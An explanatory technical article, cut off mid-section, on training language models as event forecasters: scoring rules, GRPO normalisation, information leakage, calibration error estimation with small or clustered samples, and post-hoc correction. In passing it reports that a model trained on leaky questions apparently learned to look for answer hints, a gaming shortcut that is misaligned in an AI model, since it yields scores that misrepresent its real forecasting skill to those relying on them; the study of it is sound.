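Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) set out a widely used recipe in *Future-as-Label*:

1. Choose a cutoff date. Using only news published by then, write a yes-or-no question about an event that will resolve later.
2. Give the model the question and the earlier news, and have it reason its way to a probability several times over.
3. Let a second model, which can read later news but not the forecasts, decide whether the event happened. Drop the questions it can't settle with confidence.
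4. Score every forecast against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, and subtract the group's average score. Training then makes the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

Suppose the model gives four forecasts for one event, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows how far each forecast's reward is from the group average.

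| Forecast | Event does not happen | Event happens | Average if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.115 | −0.285 | +0.035 |
| 20% | +0.085 | −0.115 | +0.045 |
| 30% | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.235 | +0.365 | −0.115 |

The 20% forecast gets the best score only on average, never on a single outcome, so the model needs many similar events to learn that 20% was right.

With small models, this noise can prevent learning. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained Qwen models on resolved questions, and they ended up answering 50% every time. In a simpler experiment, Levy took school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got about 75% of the problems right when its reward depended on the answer itself, but only about 65% when its reward depended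 on a single yes or no drawn at random with that chance. A model rewarded only for correct formatting did just as well as the latter.

Levy then replaced outcomes with prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. If a share costs 30 cents and pays a dollar when the event happens, the target is 30%. Training on 512 markets lowered the smallest model's cross-entropy against market prices from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the trained model learned to match the market, which is useful only where a good market exists.

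In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that a flaw in the training method weakened the results with real outcomes. The standard version of the algorithm, GRPO, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that this can change which probability the reward favours. If $q_k$ is the true chance of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when $k$ occurs, then in large groups the model is pushed towards

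$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In the table above, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 if the event doesn't happen and 0.24 if it does. Dividing by these numbers shrinks the lesson from the rarer outcome, and the forecast with the best average becomes 10% instead of 20%. When Ye and colleagues left the division in, their model's Brier and log scores got worse while its accuracy hardly changed. Most of the damage was to calibration.

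Repeated training on the same events is another risk, as in ordinary fine-tuning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. It cites *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model.

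### How later information leaks in

Leakage occurs when a model has information that nobody could have had on the forecast date. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish feature leakage, where the later information is in the material given to the model, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the outcome during pretraining. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example of parametric leakage. A model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank does not need to infer from it that inflation is about to rise, because it can draw on pretraining data that recorded the rise.

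The usual protection is to use only events from after the model's pretraining data end, but developers don't always publish that date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with Qwen3 in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. When prompted for their cutoff, the models usually output October 2023 or June 2024, but their weights came out in April 2025. Chandak and colleagues therefore tested only on events from May 2025 onwards. *Future-as-Label* also used a Qwen3 model, and its test forecasts start in February 2025, so the pretraining data may cover some of the test events. The model would have had the same information before forecasting training, so the measured gain from that training is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

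Feature leakage is harder to rule out. Even when a search engine restricts results by date, it can return pages that were updated after the cutoff date, or rank pages by what later turned out to matter. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of news instead of live search, and excluded articles from the last month before an event resolved.

Questions can also give away their answers. Chandak and colleagues wrote theirs from the articles that reported the outcomes, and some of the background text contained hints. They had another model rewrite those passages and discarded questions that still contained the answer. Without this step, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints. Levy checked 1,024 machine-written news summaries and found that eight contained the market price the model was supposed to predict, or a figure close to it.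 These were too few to change the result.

Leakage can make calibration look better than it is. If a model recalls the outcomes of a tenth of the test questions and assigns them 99% probability, its most confident forecasts will be right, but that accuracy may not carry over to open questions, where it has no outcomes to recall. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such problems cast doubt on claims that language models match human forecasters. The safest remedy is to collect forecasts before the outcome exists. *FutureWorld* (2026) also does this during training, using a rolling supply of open questions, but rewards arrive only after the questions resolve.

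### Five scoring rules compared

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model gets its best average score by reporting the true probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether developers' choice of rule still matters. They built 8,041 questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The questions covered politics, economics, business, science and sport, with outcomes 7 to 90 days ahead.

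They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B with LoRA, sampling eight forecasts per question and changing only the reward between copies. They left out the division by the standard deviation. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 questions each, or 6,400 questions in total. This was slightly less than one pass through the data, so the models had little chance to memorise outcomes.

Two of the rewards were the log and Brier scores. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Without the division, it would be the improper rule that pays for exaggeration. The other two belong to the beta family. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold at which a user might act, whereas a beta score weights a threshold $c$ in proportion to

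$$c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}.$$

Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight around 50%. Beta(2,8) favours low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%.

| Reward | Brier score | Mean log score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
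| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain, but they differed much more in calibration. The log score lowered the ECE to 0.043, close to the limit of what the test can detect, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of around 0.03 by chance on 965 questions. Beta(8,8) barely improved the ECE.

The gain looks more modest when compared with a constant forecast of the base rate, a baseline that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also uses. In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, so always answering 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Relative to this baseline, the skill score rose from 0.09 before training to 0.19 after training with either the log or the Brier reward.

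Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to split the improvement into less bias, less random noise and better use of information. Lower bias contributed most for every reward. With the log reward, it lowered the Brier score by about 6% of its original value, compared with 2.6% for less noise and 1.3% for better use of information. With the Brier reward, lower bias contributed a similar amount, better use of information contributed more (3.7%), and less noise contributed almost nothing.

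After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often. Only 27% of the training events had happened, so the models probably learned, in part, that most things people ask about don't happen. This helps on test questions with nearly the same base rate, but it could make forecasts worse when the base rate shifts, such as on questions where most events do happen.

Some of the differences between the log and Brier rewards were due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model three times with each reward, the average AUCs were identical, and the Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166. The log reward still had the lower average ECE, at 0.043 against 0.066, but one of its three runs had a higher ECE than the best run with the Brier reward.

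Turtel and colleagues do not say whether the 965 test questions came later than the training questions or were a random sample from the same 18 months. The similar base rates are consistent with either. With a random split, the model could train on the outcome of a March question and then be tested on a related question from January, a form of leakage. Even without leakage, both sets would cover the same wars, elections and trade disputes. The drop in ECE from 0.110 to 0.043 is therefore good evidence of better calibration on questions of the same kind, but not that the improvement would hold under distribution shift.

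### What the rules teach about rare events

Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the model forecasts $p$. The expected loss from the error, compared with reporting $q$, is

$$(p-q)^2 \quad\text{for the Brier score and}\quad q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \quad\text{for the log score.}$$

| True chance | Forecast | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
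| 50% | 50.9% | 0.00008 | 0.00016 |

The forecast in the upper row makes the event look ten times rarer than it is, which could be disastrous for someone planning for floods. The error in the lower row hardly matters to anyone. The Brier score penalises both errors equally because both are 0.9 percentage points, while the log score penalises the upper one about 87 times as much. Only the ratio between the penalties matters, because multiplying a scoring rule by a constant doesn't change which forecasts it favours.

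Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities but is less suited to very rare events, because its weight falls to zero as the threshold approaches 0%. Below about 1.5%, its weight is lower than the Brier score's. Beta(8,8) gives almost no reward for distinguishing 1% from 0.1%.

However, no scoring rule can make up for rare events that are missing from the training data. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and the model samples forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the lower forecast scores slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen. When it does, the 1% forecast scores better by 0.018 on the Brier score or 2.3 on the log score. A training set of 50 such questions has a 61% chance of containing no occurrences, in which case training with either rule would push the model's forecasts lower. If one event does occur, the log score's large reward may make the model learn too much from a single chance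 outcome.

Developers also limit the log score, because a forecast of 0% for an event that happens would otherwise score negative infinity. Turtel and colleagues clipped all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring, so the worst possible log score was about −6.9. Every forecast below 0.1% then gets the same reward, so a model trained this way can't learn the difference between a chance of one in a thousand and one in a million. Clipping also reduces the penalty for forecasts that are too low. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% should score 0.036 worse on average than a forecast of 1%, but with clipping it scores only 0.014 worse.

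Ye and colleagues used a slightly different limit in one experiment, and it causes a worse problem. They applied the log score's floor of 0.1% only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0% then gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen and −6.9, the lowest possible score, when it does. They prove that this score is not proper, because when an event's true chance is below 0.1%, reporting 0% gets a better expected score than reporting the true chance. By the same calculation, this holds up to a true chance of about 0.27%. Their main experiments used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

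The log score's advantage for rare events follows from the mathematics, but Turtel and colleagues didn't report results for those events separately, so it remains untested in their experiment.

### Tests on later events and other questions

*Future-as-Label* tests distribution shift more clearly. Its 5,120 training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025, and all its test forecasts date from February 2025 or later. One test set has 500 questions made by the same automatic process as the training questions, and the other has 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website. None of the Metaculus questions appeared in training.

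| Test set | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later automatic questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |

Training with the log score helped on both sets, and the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed an untrained Qwen3 model seven times its size. Before training, its Brier scores were hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve. After training, ECE was higher on the Metaculus questions, but some of the gap may be noise because there were only 293 of them.

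AlphaBet, the system that Ye and colleagues trained, has to find the news itself, whereas the models in the experiments above received news that had already been collected. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, searches an archive of articles, reads some of them, runs calculations and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It does this on several dates before an event resolves and gets a separate reward for each forecast. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events with 3,965 forecast dates between August 2025 and February 2026.

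Ye and colleagues tested it on events from March to May 2026. Of these, 230 came from Forecast-Dojo, which had also supplied the training events, and 343 came from FutureX, a separate benchmark. Many questions had more than two options, and the Brier scores here add up the squared errors over all of a question's options, so they can't be compared with the scores above.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
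|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Using several dates per event lowered the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. A notebook that carried the model's notes from one date to the next brought no further benefit. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model's log score was still clearly worse than that of the market prices.

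Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to different models to find out what the trained model had learned. Articles that AlphaBet had found lowered every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model's score was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's when both had the same articles, and 0.035 lower when neither had any. Much of the improvement therefore came from better default probabilities, which fits the reduction in bias that Turtel and colleagues found and raises the same concern about a change in base rates.

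Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions with short written answers, such as the name of a new prime minister, and tested it on questions from later months and from news outlets absent from training. They report better calibration on these questions and on general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. They used the same reward as RLCR because rewarding accuracy alone had harmed calibration and the Brier penalty alone had discouraged the model from attempting hard questions.

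The same training method worked less well when the task changed. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air with articles supplied in advance, then had the model do its own searching. Its Brier score improved on FutureX (from 0.612 to 0.583) but got worse on Forecast-Dojo (from 0.731 to 0.765). The trained model also used its tools less often than the untrained one (8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4).

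All these test periods begin soon after training ends, and the main comparisons don't exclude any whole subject from the training questions. A developer who wants to forecast epidemics with a model trained mostly on politics and business would have to check its calibration on epidemics, and might still need to correct its probabilities.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The best systems are specialised ones built around language models, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with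 hundreds of entrants.

That live contest matters because an earlier claim of parity rested on weaker evidence. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts had not been updated for two years.

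The success may not extend to other kinds of questions. About a year before the *Astral Codex Ten* article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Both people and AI systems have also had difficulty forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year, as one would expect if they kept relying on base rates from a slower period.

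## Why small datasets and rare events say little about calibration

Even thousands of forecasts can provide little evidence about calibration if their outcomes all depend on the same few events. Suppose that each week a model estimates the probability that flu admissions will rise the following week in each of 52 jurisdictions. After three 30-week seasons, it has made 4,680 forecasts. But if a new strain makes one winter unusually bad, the model's probabilities may be too low almost everywhere for months, and that season's 1,560 forecasts would mostly reflect the same mistake.

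### Effective sample size

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. Suppose $n$ rows fall into clusters of $m$ rows each, and two rows from the same cluster have an average correlation of $\rho$. If each row has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average over all rows is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],$$

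because each row shares part of its error with $m-1$ others. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For the flu forecasts, each season is a cluster of 1,560 rows. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 1{,}559 \times 0.1 = 156.9$, so the rows across all seasons are equivalent to about 30 independent observations. The last column of the table shows the standard error of the coverage estimated from the rows for 80% prediction intervals.

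| Correlation within a season | Effective sample size | Standard error of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,680 | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 | 282 | 2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 30 | 7.3 points |
| 0.3 | 10 | 12.7 points |

Adding more jurisdictions or weeks barely helps. As the clusters grow, the effective sample size approaches 30, the number of seasons divided by $\rho$. Another season would add about ten effective observations. The correlation is also hard to estimate from three seasons, so it's better to try several plausible values than to rely on one.

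The relevant correlation depends on what is being averaged. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, studies cutoffs estimated from clustered data, such as the value that 90% of outcomes should fall below. For these estimates, the relevant correlation is how strongly members of a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff. In one set of documents, 1,000 rows carried the same information as 217 independent rows about the median and 621 about the 95th percentile. The correlation of the raw values can be misleading. When Noonan scored exam-like questions with a small language model, the scores of questions about the same paragraph had almost no correlation (−0.003), but the indicators of whether each score exceeded the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.064.

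Clusters of unequal size reduce the effective sample size further. Noonan replaces the cluster size $m$ with $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$, which gives large clusters more weight. If one flu season supplied 3,120 of the 4,680 rows and the other two supplied 780 each, the effective sample size would fall from 30 to 20.

### Why a random split hides the shift between seasons

Developers often test a model on a random fifth of the rows, which they leave out of training. With the flu data, nearly every test row would then closely resemble a training row, such as one for the same state a week earlier or a neighbouring state in the same week. The test would measure how well the model predicts missing rows from seasons it was trained on.

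Suppose admissions rose in 20% of the rows in season A, 30% in season B and 60% in season C. A simple model identifies the season from its inputs and predicts that season's frequency in the training data. For a season outside the training data, it predicts the average of the training seasons' frequencies.

| Season | Actual frequency | Forecast, random split | Forecast, season held out |
|---|---|---|---|
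| A | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 25% |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated on the random split, but its calibration error averages 23 percentage points when each season is held out in turn. The second result is a better guide to how it would do next winter. The held-out forecasts also rank the seasons in the wrong order. The worst season gets the lowest forecast because removing it from training lowers the average used to forecast it. An AUC computed across all three seasons would therefore be below 0.5, so it is safer to compute AUC within each season.

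Repeating the random split a hundred times would not help. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that repetition can make an estimate very stable even when it measures the wrong thing. They recommend first deciding what will be new when the model is in use, such as the season for a model that will forecast next winter, or the country for one that will serve a new country. In their medical example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units for any claim about new people.

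Random splits aren't always so misleading. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) argues that the false optimism comes from correlation within clusters, and that other survey design features, such as unequal weights, tend to have the opposite effect. In the American health surveys it examined, outcomes within a cluster had correlations of only 0.002 to 0.012, so a random split may do little harm there. But even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample size of the 4,680 flu rows to 282, so a test can be nearly unbiased and still be far less precise than its row count suggests.

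### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten forecasts of 75%. The closest possible results are seven or eight events, but there is a 47% chance of getting some other number, in which case the observed frequency is at least 15 points from the forecast. ECE takes the absolute value of each such gap, so chance errors in different bins can't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, its expected value is roughly

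$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bar p_b(1-\bar p_b)}{\pi\, n_b}}$$

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, 0.03 with 1,000, and 0.01 with 10,000. Correlation raises the ECE. For the 4,680 flu forecasts spread over ten bins, it would be about 0.015 if the forecasts were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within seasons, it would be about 0.06, and most bins would probably be wrong in the same direction.

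Using fewer bins reduces the noise but can hide real errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a wide bin. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) use simulated forecasts in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* to show that binned ECE can therefore be too low as well as too high. In their calculations, a test with fewer than 500 samples could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples.

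The bias also distorts comparisons between models because, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, it depends on a model's accuracy. For example, two perfectly calibrated models might have confidence near 95% and near 70% in every answer. If 100 answers from each are sorted into ten equal groups, their ECEs will average about 0.06 and 0.11, so the less accurate model will look worse calibrated.

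### Corrected and smoothed versions

Debiased estimators subtract the part of the calibration error that chance would produce. They usually use the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, which is simple to correct. If six of ten events forecast at 75% occur, the squared gap is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the estimated sampling variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 / 9 = 0.0267$. The corrected value is −0.004, so this bin gives no sign of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that with $B$ bins and a small number of samples $n$, the debiased estimator's error is proportional to $\sqrt{B}/n$, compared with $B/n$ for the uncorrected one. The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate is still noisy.

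Roelofs and colleagues propose an alternative that puts the same number of forecasts in each bin and uses as many bins as it can while keeping the observed frequency rising with confidence. It had less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models but more on perfectly calibrated ones. To choose between the two, a developer would have to know roughly how well calibrated the model was.

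Bin edges cause another problem, since moving a forecast from 0.799 to 0.801 can change the ECE abruptly. Instead of using bins, *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) takes a weighted average of the differences between outcomes and forecasts at each probability, giving more weight to closer forecasts, and then measures the size of these averages. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets the width of the smoothing equal to the resulting calibration error, so the user doesn't have to choose it. Smoothing removes the jumps, but chance differences in a small dataset still count as error, and opposite errors at nearby probabilities can still cancel.

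Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a correction to some of the forecasts and measure how much it improves the rest. A correction that fits only noise won't improve the other forecasts, so on average the estimate is no higher than the true calibration error. In two-class tests with a known true error, versions of this method overestimated the absolute calibration error in 13% to 34% of trials, while most methods that fitted and measured on the same data did so in 69% to 98%. But the smallest test set had 915 rows, and with far fewer the method would probably miss much of the error. Berta and colleagues also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in a very simple setting.

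A confidence interval would at least show how uncertain an ECE estimate is, but the usual method, the bootstrap, can fail. It repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and computes the ECE of each sample. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, and both inflate the ECE. In simulations with 100 forecasts, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90% of the time when that error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave an interval of 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while their method gave 0% to 8.3%, which is consistent with perfect calibration. Their method assumes independent observations, so it wouldn't solve the problem of three flu seasons.

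### Events that have rarely or never happened

If an event has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. If none of 100 events forecast at 1% occur, the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests for harmful output from AI models. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without an event.

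The rule assumes independent trials, so it is much weaker for events that affect a whole season. Three flu seasons without a pandemic can only rule out an annual probability above 63%, no matter how many jurisdictions reported each week.

Even a long run without events is only weak evidence for one low probability over another. Kaur compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. After 520 trials with no event, the odds in favour of the higher rate should fall only to 0.77 times their previous value.

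When some events do occur, the usual question is whether there were too many. To tell a true rate $p_1$ from a stated rate $p_0$ with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of independent forecasts needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

| Stated probability | True frequency | Independent forecasts needed |
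|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 26 |
| 10% | 20% | 86 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

In every row, the event happens twice as often as forecast. With 980 forecasts of 1%, we would expect about 10 events if the forecasts are right and 20 if the true rate is 2%. The formula is an approximation, and an exact test needs somewhat more forecasts. If each flu season is equivalent to ten independent observations, collecting 980 would take 98 seasons. The correlation may be lower for rare events, as in Noonan's documents, but it could also be higher if rare events tend to happen in many places at once.

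Language models present the same difficulty when correct answers are rare. The models trained with CALIBER, which asks for confidence before and after reasoning, answered only about 5% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions correctly, or roughly 216. This is plenty to establish the overconfidence that Finlay and colleagues found on SimpleQA, since the standard error of the accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points.

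Measuring how well the models' confidence picks out the few correct answers is much harder. The smaller model had an AUC of 0.669 with CALIBER and 0.655 with RLCR, the method that rewards a single confidence at the end. With about 216 correct answers, each AUC has a standard error of around 0.02, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A developer with only 200 such questions would expect ten correct answers and a standard error of about 0.10. A true AUC of 0.67 could then plausibly be measured as anything from 0.48 to 0.86.

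Asking the same questions again would add little information about calibration. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each of GPQA's 198 science questions, or 2,376 in all. If the correctness of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 2,376 answers would give about as much information as 366 independent ones.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Rare events matter most when they happen, but judging forecasters only on those occasions rewards exaggeration. Suppose a flood has a 10% chance each spring, and we score forecasts only in years with a flood. A forecaster who correctly says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 in each of those years, while one who always says 100% gets a perfect score of 0.

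*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome, and another knew only the long-run distribution. A third, the "extremist", had the same information as the first but always added 2.5 to its forecasts, a very large error when the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

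| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the cases with the highest outcomes. The same reversal occurs when the forecasts are probability distributions scored with a proper scoring rule. Selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best forecasts then tend to be too low for the highest outcomes.

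A collection of past floods or epidemics selects cases by their outcome, so it leaves out the occasions when warning signs appeared but no disaster followed. A model tested on it would do well by predicting disaster every time. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this problem. For example, an evaluator can take all the occasions on which a model gave at least a 30% chance of a flood and count how many floods occurred.

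Another solution is to keep every case but put more weight on the extreme part of the forecast. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$" and adds it up over every threshold $z$. A weighted version counts only thresholds above some high level $r$:

$$\int_r^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}(y \le z)\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. An exaggerated forecast is now penalized whenever the extreme doesn't happen. In the simulation, this put the extremist back in last place, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar solution for single-number forecasts.

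Weighting scores toward extreme events doesn't make up for a lack of them. The forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019, almost the same as the best forecaster. Lerch and colleagues found that, at extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score identified the better of two forecasts much more often than the weighted scores did.

### How to test calibration on a small dataset

The test set should consist of whole seasons or whole events, such as every row about one storm. With three flu seasons, a developer can train on two and test on the third, then rotate. Testing only on seasons later than the training seasons is stricter, because the model never trains on data from after the test period, but it leaves even fewer tests. Baygin and colleagues stress that anything learned from data, including the choice between models and any correction to their probabilities, must come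 from the training seasons alone.

Proper scores are especially useful for comparing models on a small dataset, because the average Brier score, unlike ECE, has no upward bias in small samples. Both models should be scored on the same cases, so that neither scores better just because its cases were easier. Suppose a new model improves the Brier score by 0.03 in one season and 0.01 in another, but worsens it by 0.01 in the third. The average gain is 0.01, but a 95% t-interval from the three seasonal values runs from about −0.04 to 0.06, so the new model may well be worse. If the differences on individual rows have a standard deviation of 0.15, treating all 4,680 rows as independent would give an interval from 0.006 to 0.014, and the gain would look certain.

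With more clusters, the developer can use a bootstrap that draws whole seasons or events and keeps all their rows together. Three seasons are too few for this, because they allow only ten different resamples, and on average one resample in nine contains the same season three times. Reporting each season separately is then more honest.

When a language model answers questions, the cluster may be a single question. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) compares two measures of confidence by resampling whole questions, keeping both measures for each question together. One comparison had only 26 relevant questions, too few for a stable interval, so the paper reports none. If several questions concern the same article or event, they should be resampled together too.

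To check calibration itself, a developer with 100 forecasts should start with one comparison, such as the average forecast against the overall frequency, or the coverage of one set of intervals. Splitting the forecasts into ten bins to compute the ECE leaves an average of only ten per bin. If the ECE is needed anyway, a simulation can show how much of it chance would explain. The simulation draws outcomes at random from the model's own probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few thousand times. The simulated outcomes must be correlated within seasons as the real ones are, or the simulation will underestimate the ECE that chance alone would produce.

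## Correcting probabilities after training with few examples

A dataset too small to confirm that a model is calibrated can still be large enough to correct a big, simple error. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and 12 of 20 answers are wrong, its probabilities are clearly too high. Post-hoc calibration fits a correction to a trained model's probabilities without changing the model. How well it works depends on how many parameters the correction has and whether the labelled examples resemble the cases the model will be used on.

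### Temperature and affine scaling

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature. If the logits for $K$ options are $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the corrected probability of option $k$ is

$$p'_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The developer chooses the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples. For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the temperature $T$, so a temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. No temperature can change a forecast of 50% or bring a forecast of 60% below 50%. Temperature scaling therefore couldn't have corrected the summer influenza forecasts, where 60% should have become 16%.

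Affine scaling adds an offset. For a yes-or-no event it is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who published it in 1999:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Setting $b=0$ gives temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. Setting $a=1$ and calculating $b$ from the old and new base rates gives the base-rate correction. With more options, each option has its own offset, and the slopes can also differ:

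| Correction | Numbers to learn, 2 options | Numbers to learn, 77 options |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 |
| One slope, an offset for each option | 2 | 77 |
| A slope and an offset for each option | 3 | 153 |
| A full matrix of slopes, plus offsets | 3 | 5,928 |

These counts leave out one offset because adding the same constant to every offset doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a non-decreasing step function, and the number of steps depends on the data.

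### Corrections borrowed from another task

An offset learned on one task can make calibration worse on another. Suppose a model underestimates how often it succeeds on an easy task, and Platt scaling learns $a=1$ and $b=1.4$. The correction turns 60% into 86% on every task, including a harder one where 60% was right.

Afrin and Shihab measured this with eight of their small language-model judges. They fitted each correction to 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another. They also fitted corrections to 16 labelled answers from the new task. The table gives averages over 448 transfers, with Brier scores calculated from the reported changes.

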